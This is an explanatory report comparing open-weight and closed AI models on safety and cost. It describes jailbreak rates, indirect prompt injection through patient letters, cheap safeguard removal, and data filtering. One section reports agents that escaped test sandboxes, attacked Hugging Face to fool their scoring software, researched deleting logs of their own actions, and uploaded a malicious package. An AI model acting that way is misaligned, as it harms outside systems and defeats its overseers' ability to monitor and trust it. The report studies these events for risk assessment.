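| Gemini 4 family | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
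| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports on a test that included four open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot. The best of them cheated about 20 times as often as Astra, but only about a quarter as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that insisted on a closed model could therefore end up with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated the most in the test. How a developer trains its model seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights, though four open models are too few to be sure.

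The results for single models are imprecise. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its tie with Fable 5.2 is weak evidence that their true rates are equal. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers and is developing more tests with Nvidia, whose own model did badly.

### How often models give in to dangerous requests

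Gray Swan also measures how often a jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 5.7% the chance would be about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never work, but Faisal reports that safeguards did weaken under sustained pressure. A closed provider can notice the failed attempts and close the account before one succeeds, but nobody would notice them on a private copy of Kimi.

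Open-weight models have often done worse on such tests. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI used a common jailbreak to make plainly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for American models. American and British testers who evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

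A public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026 had a similar result. Contestants made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with a 0.3% success rate, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. In an earlier contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, about 3.4%. The tasks differed between the two contests, so the lower rate in 2026 does not prove that models have become safer.

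Hospitals should probably worry more about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. A patient's letter could contain instructions for an AI agent to send medical records to a stranger. Faisal reports a success rate of 94.3% against Nemotron, apparently for attackers who had up to 15 tries. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, although some cheated often. No single score covers every danger, so a buyer needs to look at the result for the one it faces.

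Anyone can run such tests on an open-weight model without its developer's permission. For instance, the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from an outside firm.

### Models that broke out of their tests

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from the four largest American developers of closed models had entered real computer systems during tests.

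The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked so that they could fool it. They also researched how to fake or delete the records of their own actions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other incidents in which OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate and attacked a software repository.

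*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure. The company disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

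CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that British government testers saw agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models take unauthorised actions online.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 did something similar. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that it used a configuration mistake to get out of a British test environment and onto the internet, looking for the answers to its test. The page reports no direct harm.

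The longer list of closed models does not prove that they behave worse, because their developers run huge numbers of tests and several have published what went wrong. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating and warns that the monitor may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

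Keeping the weights private did not prevent any of the break-ins, because the models were running on their developers' or testers' systems. It did help afterwards, because OpenAI could shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If a downloaded copy of Kimi attacked a company, Moonshot could not shut it down.

### An AI without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, hopes to avoid such behaviour by building an AI that has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain the data it had seen. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, and would take no other actions.

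Scientist AI could also act as a check on ordinary agents. Before a hospital's agent changed a prescription, for example, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the change was to hurt the patient, and other software would block the change if the risk was too high.

The 2025 paper gives arguments and a research plan but doesn't test a finished system, so it doesn't show whether Scientist AI would estimate risks accurately or whether a clever agent could fool it. The design alone would not make open weights safe. Someone with a copy could connect Scientist AI to a program that acts on its answers, or run a dangerous agent without it.

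### How long safeguards last

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has acquired most of its knowledge. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards can be cheap. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises Anthropic's September tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were removed for about $1,200. In the same tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Vonk usually recommends running models on your own machine because nobody can take them away or change them, but he recognises that this also makes GLM-5.3 dangerous.

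Only one person has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, since others can download the modified version. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that one of the best existing methods quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards.

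### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and filtered the training data for some of them.

The researchers first flagged any document that contained at least two terms related to dangerous biology. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

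The researchers then asked the models questions about weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

The protection from filtering also lasted much longer than ordinary safeguards, which earlier researchers could usually undo within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. But each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. A government or a well-funded group could train for much longer, and the experiment does not show when the protection would fail.

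A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but a combined attack defeated every defence they tried. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage may not need the model's help, although a more capable model might explain or apply the passage better than that person could.

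### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology, because a model learns much of it by learning to program. The hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept rising during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both for the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming material.

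It then compared the two versions on a private test. Each model had three attempts to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The DeepSeek and Kimi K3 figures come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills reduced the number of tasks it could solve by only about a tenth. The released version still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3, though slightly fewer than V4.1 Flash, another open model.

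Moonshot may have started filtering its data too late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which had already learned from a vast amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Moonshot's comparison also does not measure whether someone could restore the missing skills with further training.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers the new model weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this standard becomes looser every time a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking. It also doesn't account for a closed provider's ability to block attacks.

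Even so, Moonshot published a direct comparison of its model with and without the removal, which Maier calls rare. If other developers did the same, outsiders would learn which methods work.

### Knowledge that developers can remove

Filtering training data limits legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a separate frontier model for the laboratory would be very expensive.

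Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tested a cheaper method called GRAM (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). It adds a module, a small group of extra weights, for each sensitive subject. Training on virology texts mostly changes the virology module, so the developer can later delete that module and remove most of what the model learned about virology. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the full one to vetted laboratories as a hosted service.

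In their most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. They made five versions of it with different modules left in. Each version did about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and the five together took a fifth of the compute needed to train five such models. The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as it was after filtering. With a rival method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, the knowledge almost fully returned in the same test.

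GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. That matters because most internet text lacks accurate labels.

The method is still far from use in a model like Kimi. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text on a subject, not how well the models could carry out an attack. They have yet to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, larger models lost more of their ability to predict text on the removed subject, but they still predicted it better than smaller models did. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will, although Amodei cited the research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

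### Which models attackers use

Attackers use closed models as well as open ones. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

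Resold access makes closed models harder to police, because the provider may not know who is sending the requests. The provider can still refuse requests and close the account when it notices an attack, which forces the attacker to find another seller. An attacker using a downloaded model with its safeguards removed faces neither refusals nor account closures, although the model may be less capable. The NCSC's finding does not show whether resold access or downloaded models add more to the danger.

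Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that Claude's safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Trusted-access schemes can reduce this problem, but only for defenders who joined one before an attack begins.

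The attacks the NCSC described were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A hospital can therefore do much to protect itself, whichever models its attackers use, by installing updates promptly and limiting what its own AI agents can access.

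## What it costs to run, adapt or train an open model

A hospital that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro pays nothing for the weights, but it needs machines to run them and staff to maintain the machines. Renting the smallest suitable server costs about $330,000 to $470,000 a year. A hosting company that already runs the model can summarise a patient's letter for about a cent. For most users, using a hosting company is far cheaper, and they can still switch to another one. Adapting an open model can cost a few thousand dollars. Training a new frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, not including the preliminary experiments.

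### Fitting the model into memory

The July version of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits each, so they should take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). Rounding a finished model's weights from 16 bits to 4 usually makes the model worse. Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that Moonshot avoided this by rounding the weights during training, so the model learned to work with the rounded numbers.

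The actual file is 1.56 TB. According to AMD (2026), which makes accelerators and has run K3 on eight of them, about 1,446 gigabytes (GB) are 4-bit weights and the scaling factors needed to read them. The other 115 GB or so are parts of the model that Moonshot mostly kept at 16 bits.

An AI server usually holds eight accelerators. Whether K3 fits depends on how much memory each one has.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Memory of eight | Compared with the 1.56 TB file |
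|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 921 GB short |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | 433 GB short |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1.54 TB | 25 GB short |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | 743 GB to spare |

Eight B200s fall less than 2% short of the memory needed to load K3, according to Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs. Owners of older chips can link several servers instead. Hyperstack, another rental company, runs K3 on 32 H100s in four servers.

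The server uses the spare memory to store data about every conversation in progress. K3 accepts up to a million tokens in one conversation. Dugan estimates that an eight-accelerator server has room for about 40 conversations of that length, or about 600 of 8,000 tokens.

Tests in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) suggest a lower number for long conversations. LMSYS is the group behind SGLang, software for running models on servers. On eight Nvidia GB300s, the usual way of dividing the work left room for only 1.5 million tokens, because each accelerator kept its own copy of much of the data. With software that split that data among the accelerators, the same hardware had room for 12.2 million tokens, or about 12 full-length conversations.

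### Why unused weights still take up memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process each token. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token.

The other 880 still have to be in memory because the next token may need them. If the hospital kept them on a disk that reads 10 GB a second, loading the 104 billion weights for one token, which take up about 52 GB, would take about five seconds. A 500-token summary would take more than 40 minutes. Eight of AMD's accelerators can in theory read the same 52 GB from their own memory in less than a thousandth of a second.

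A mixture-of-experts model therefore reduces calculation but not memory use. This suits a company with thousands of simultaneous users much better than a hospital with a few, because an accelerator has to read an expert's weights from memory whether one token uses them or a hundred do. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert only one token on average. With 5,600 tokens, each expert gets about 100, and the accelerator does far more calculation each time it reads the weights.

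Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators because K3 runs more efficiently on a large group with fast connections. A single copy of the weights fills 68% of the memory of eight 288 GB accelerators but only about 8% of the memory of 64, which leaves much more room for conversations. In the larger group, each accelerator can also hold fewer experts and use them more often. Fast connections matter because tokens have to travel to whichever accelerator holds the right expert.

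K3 can run on eight accelerators, but may not run well. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, another program for running models, gives eight as the minimum and recommends several servers for production traffic. Relying on one server would also give a hospital its own single point of failure. A second server would protect it from a breakdown but double the rent.

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about as much memory as K3, so a server that can run K3 should also be able to run K3.1 Pro. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion weights, uses the same 104 billion for each token, and takes up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot also changed some layers so that long conversations take fewer resources to process.

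### A year's rent

To turn an hourly price into a yearly one, multiply it by the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Rented hardware | Price per hour | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI350X from DigitalOcean, July 2026 | $38 | about $334,000 |
| 8 Nvidia B300 from Spheron, November 2026 | $53.92 | about $472,000 |
| 32 Nvidia H100 from Hyperstack | $64 | about $561,000 |

The H100 is the cheapest chip to rent, at $2 an hour from Hyperstack, but it makes the most expensive set-up because K3 needs 32 of them, for a total of $64 an hour. H100s also cannot calculate directly with 4-bit weights and have to convert them first, which loses some of the speed that Moonshot's format allows.

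Spheron's figure is a spot price, which usually means the rental company can take the machine back when someone else will pay more. A hospital that checks prescriptions with K3 could not accept that and would probably have to pay more for a guaranteed server. DigitalOcean's price is for a reserved machine, which the customer pays for whether or not anyone uses the model.

### When self-hosting is cheaper

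A hosting company charges separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Self-hosting costs nearly the same however many tokens the model handles, until the server is full. It becomes cheaper when the monthly number of written tokens passes

*V* = *C* / (*p* + *r* × *q*)

where *C* is the monthly cost of self-hosting, *p* is the host's price for a million written tokens, *q* is its price for a million tokens read, and *r* is the number of tokens read for each one written. *V* is then in millions of tokens.

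Suppose the hospital uses K3.1 Pro to summarise letters. The model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 500 for each letter, so *r* is 5. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 for a million tokens read and $10 for a million written. DigitalOcean's server costs about $27,800 a month. The break-even point is 27,800 / (10 + 5 × 2) = 1,390 million written tokens a month.

That is 2.78 million letters a month, or more than 90,000 a day. The host charges one cent per letter, half for reading it and half for writing the summary. A hospital with 5,000 letters a day would pay about $1,500 a month, roughly a twentieth of the server's rent.

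The server also has to write 529 tokens a second, day and night, to produce 1,390 million a month. LMSYS measured 541 a second on eight GB300s running 48 coding agents at once. Summarizing a letter involves much less text than a coding agent's conversation, so the hospital's server might be faster, though AMD's chips could also perform differently. Newer software also helps. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that in October, Nvidia's engineers made K3 write 1.31 to 1.58 times as fast on eight GB300s, in tests without a common speed-up technique.

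But most hospitals send few letters at night. If nearly all the work came in eight hours, the server would have to generate about 1,590 tokens a second during those hours to reach the same monthly total. It probably could not, so the hospital would need a second server and the break-even point would move further away.

Dugan makes a similar calculation for K3, counting only output tokens, at $15 a million. Self-hosting breaks even at about 1.8 billion tokens a month, or roughly 700 a second. At K3.1 Pro's lower price, the break-even point rises to 2.8 billion, or nearly 1,060 a second. Moonshot's price cut made self-hosting less attractive, even though the new model runs on the same hardware.

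He also estimates that a heavy user needs 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 with K3 or $500 with K3.1 Pro. The server therefore breaks even at around 40 such users compared with K3, and about 56 compared with K3.1 Pro. A large software company could have that many, especially if each employee runs several agents. DigitalOcean, which employs Dugan, earns money from both servers and tokens.

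None of these calculations includes staff. If the hospital hired two engineers at $150,000 a year each, it would spend another $25,000 a month, and the break-even point would nearly double. A hospital might still choose its own server, even though the host is cheaper, to keep patients' records on its premises or to have a model that nobody else can switch off.

### What each level of hardware can run

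K3.1 Pro is an extreme case, since most open-weight models are much smaller. Mozilla uses Artificial Analysis scores to compare the best models that run on each level of hardware. The best model for one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best for one GPU scores 23 points below. Mozilla puts the gap between the best open and closed models at 3 points. An organisation that limits itself to one GPU therefore gives up far more ability than one that rents the best open model instead of the best closed one.

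The table lists these losses with examples and yearly rents based on the prices above. The range for one accelerator runs from the rent for an H100 to the rent for an MI350X.

| Where the model runs | Example | Points lost | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Gemma 4 26B | Probably more than 23 | None |
| One accelerator | gpt-oss-120b | 23 | $18,000–42,000 |
| One server | Kimi K2.6 | 10 | $334,000–472,000 |
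| Cluster of 64 accelerators | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | $2.7–3.8 million |
| Competing host | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | None, but a charge for each token |

The personal computer costs nothing extra if the hospital already owns it. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) recommends Google's Gemma 4 26B for a machine with 16 GB of memory. The site is not a strong source, but the arithmetic supports its recommendation, because 26 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 13 GB. A model of that size may summarise a short letter well enough, and the hospital can run it without sending the letter off site.

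One accelerator can hold a much larger model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 GB at 4 bits each and fit on an 80 GB H100. Dugan notes that companies usually rent out these chips singly or in groups of eight, so a hospital that wants a number in between may have trouble finding it.

K3 fits on one server with eight of the newest accelerators, so for its one-server figure Mozilla probably counted K3 as a cluster model or assumed older chips. A hospital with the newest server could run K3 and lose almost no ability, though it would serve fewer people at once. With an older server, it could use something like Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* explains how to run that model on eight AMD MI300X accelerators, which came out in 2023.

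Renting from a competing host is the only cheap way to use the best open models. LMSYS thanks seven companies, including Google Cloud, DigitalOcean and Nebius, for using its software to serve K3, so customers have several alternatives to Moonshot, the model's developer.

Competition among hosts has not necessarily made the model cheaper. DigitalOcean charges the same for K3 as Moonshot does, and Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) lists the same $2 and $10 prices that Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also keeps some power over these companies through K3's licence, which Dugan warns puts conditions on commercial hosts whose revenue passes certain limits.

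### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Mozilla tracks the cheapest model that can match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and finds that its price fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or about threefold a year on average. A job that cost $60,000 at the start of that period would cost about $1,000 at the end.

The rate of decline depends on which models and tasks are compared. Mozilla earlier estimated that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years, or 1.8 to 3.7 a year. Both estimates are for the cost of matching an older level of performance. A customer who always wants the best model may see no fall, because each new model has its own price.

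The best open models are no longer always cheaper than closed ones. K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Two models with the same price per token can still cost different amounts to use, because one may need more tokens to finish the same task.

Prices can also rise. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Customers could look for a cheaper host, but other hosts may raise their prices too if chips are scarce, as they were early in the year.

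The GPU time needed to produce each token is still falling. vLLM (2026) reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system handled 7.8 times as much work per GPU as the older GB200 in a test with AI agents, at the same speed for each user. Nvidia helped write the report, and the results come from early tests. The saving also depends on the price of the new chips. If a Vera Rubin GPU costs three times as much to rent as a GB200 GPU, the cost per token would fall by a factor of only about 2.6.

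Software can lower the cost of running a model without new chips. When LMSYS first ran K3, a single user got 44 tokens a second. Better use of the same kind of hardware raised this to about 113. LMSYS then added speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, and reached 423. These gains are for one user at a time. The saving is smaller on a busy server, where checking wrong predictions takes time away from other users.

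The cost of running a given model will probably keep falling, but customers may not receive all of the savings. A hospital that signs a three-year contract for a server risks overpaying, because a host with newer chips may soon offer the same model for much less.

### What developers find difficult

Hardware is only one obstacle to using open models. In a survey, Mozilla asked developers what makes these models difficult to use, and 1,411 answered.

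| Challenge | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty of fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Developers chose infrastructure most often, but maintenance, deployment and support were each almost as common. These three are all partly problems of staff and tools. Respondents could choose several answers, so adding the shares together would count some people more than once.

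Between 25% and 29% of developers named cost in every region except Oceania, where only 39 people took part. The share who named deployment varied much more, from 11% in East Asia outside Greater China to 30% in South America.

Mozilla also compared developers who still used open models with those who had stopped. The two groups mentioned cost about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to mention operational problems. This suggests that difficult upkeep drives more developers away than high bills do, though the comparison may miss developers who never started because they could not afford the hardware.

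Open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a real product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Business Standard (2026) reports that large companies did little better than small ones, with success rates of 57% and 53%. Mozilla concludes that large companies can often solve the problems of deploying closed models by buying support, but cannot yet do the same for open ones.

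That conclusion seems a little too strong, because engineers and tools also cost money, and a company that hires enough good engineers can run almost any open model. But the result suggests that a grant for GPUs alone would not be enough for a hospital with nobody to install updates or answer a call at night.

The survey has other limits. The research company SlashData ran it in May 2026 with 1,494 developers in total, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. That was two months before K3, so the respondents were probably describing smaller models that needed less hardware. Developers may also know less about budgets than their managers do. But Mozilla supports open AI, so its finding that open models are harder to deploy is more convincing.

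### The cost of adapting a model

A hospital may want a model that follows the hospital's rules for writing summaries or can interpret its abbreviations. The hospital could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of such work. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, because the computer has to store the weight and several numbers for updating it. Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion weights in K3 would therefore take about 45 TB, or the memory of 156 accelerators with 288 GB each.

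A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra ones, which the server adds to the model's calculations. LMSYS used LoRA on K3 with 64 GB300s for 12 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. At Spheron's B300 price of $6.74 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $5,200. One year's rent for an eight-GPU server would pay for about 90 such runs.

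K3 practised on mathematics problems and received a reward for correct answers. Its score on a 30-question school mathematics competition rose from 13 to 23, and was still rising when the time ran out. But LMSYS limited each answer to 4,096 tokens and counted longer ones as wrong, so K3 may already have been able to solve many of the problems and only learned to finish within the limit. The experiment shows that people outside Moonshot can change K3's behaviour for a few thousand dollars, but it is weaker evidence that they can teach it something new.

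The full project would cost more, because the hospital would also have to prepare examples, try several settings, and repeat its safety tests on the adapted model. It might spend more on doctors' time marking summaries than on GPUs. It could instead pay Together AI or a similar company to do the training, or adapt a smaller model on a single accelerator.

Adaptation can go much further than this. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot used far more compute than before for this later stage, which included practice in hundreds of subjects. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. Another company could start from K3's published weights and skip the most expensive stage, but it would still need the compute, exercises and specialists for the rest.

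### The cost of training a model from scratch

Developers often describe the cost of a model as the cost of its final training run. This is the easiest part to estimate. Training takes about six calculations for each active weight and each token of text, so the total is

calculations = 6 × active weights × tokens.

An H100 running at roughly 40% of its top 16-bit speed can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ training calculations a second. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour, training a small model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text would cost about $58,000. The other figures in the table are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the calculations used to train larger models.

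| Final training run | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 7 billion weights | 29,000 | $58,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 4 million | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 36–48 million | $73–97 million |

These figures are rough, especially for GPT-5, and the developers used different chips at different prices. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a guess of about $26 million for the final run, which a wealthy university could pay at least once.

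The final training run is only part of the cost. Developers first train many smaller models to choose the design and the mixture of texts, and some large runs fail. When DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million in 2024, it stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took the figure for the whole cost. If a developer spends four times as much on experiments as on the final run, a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost $40 million in compute instead of $8 million, not including researchers' pay.

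The final training run can be a small part of a developer's spending on compute. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure, so it must have spent around $17 billion in 2025. A $97 million run for GPT-5 is less than 1% of that. The rest paid for answering customers' questions, experiments and other models, so the cost of the experiments alone can't be worked out from these figures. But they help explain why Konwinski puts the cost of a new version of a frontier model in the billions when the final run appears to cost so much less.

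A later developer can save on experiments by copying published designs, but it still has to test them because a design that works at one model size may fail at another.

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to a 2024 study by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI and others, which Woodward and Rogoyski use for their estimate. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-5's final run until December 2026, the final run of a frontier model would then cost roughly $200 million to $500 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also points to continued growth, finding that the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Costs can rise more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculations for the same money.

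At these rates, a university that could afford a frontier run today could pay for only a half to less than a third of one next year, and a quarter to a twelfth the year after. Stanford HAI reports that companies already produce more than 90% of notable AI models.

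## Whether researchers, auditors and governments can get enough compute

Hardly any university or government can pay for a frontier training run, but most research and testing needs far less compute. A typical university group can study and adapt small open models. Auditors can afford to test an AI agent once, but often can't afford to repeat the test enough times to trust the result. Many governments could host a strong open-weight model for their hospitals and ministries, but most would need American chips.

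### How universities fell behind

Academic labs built about 65% of the most compute-intensive AI models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined 650 notable models and counted those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion weights, companies built 16 by themselves and universities built one.

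Many academics turned to studying models that companies had published. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers on Google's BERT model rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that universities would be less able to scrutinise the most influential models if they could not build anything similar.

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 what hardware they could use. Respondents could typically get four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting chips from a cloud company. Khandelwal's team then estimated how long such hardware would take to train models from Pythia, a fully open family, by timing a few training steps with the best software settings they could find and extrapolating to the full run.

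| Model | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Pythia's developers used 64 GPUs for three days (192 GPU-days) to train the smallest of these models. Khandelwal and colleagues needed only 72 GPU-days. A university group with four GPUs could therefore train a small model from scratch if it was willing to wait, but a model with 6.9 billion weights would occupy those GPUs for nearly six months.

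### What researchers have now

The 2024 survey was small and spread by word of mouth, but later studies of published papers had similar findings. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that the median paper used four GPUs. Only about 13% of the papers were about pretraining. Most of the others adapted finished models or studied how they behave in use, and Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular.

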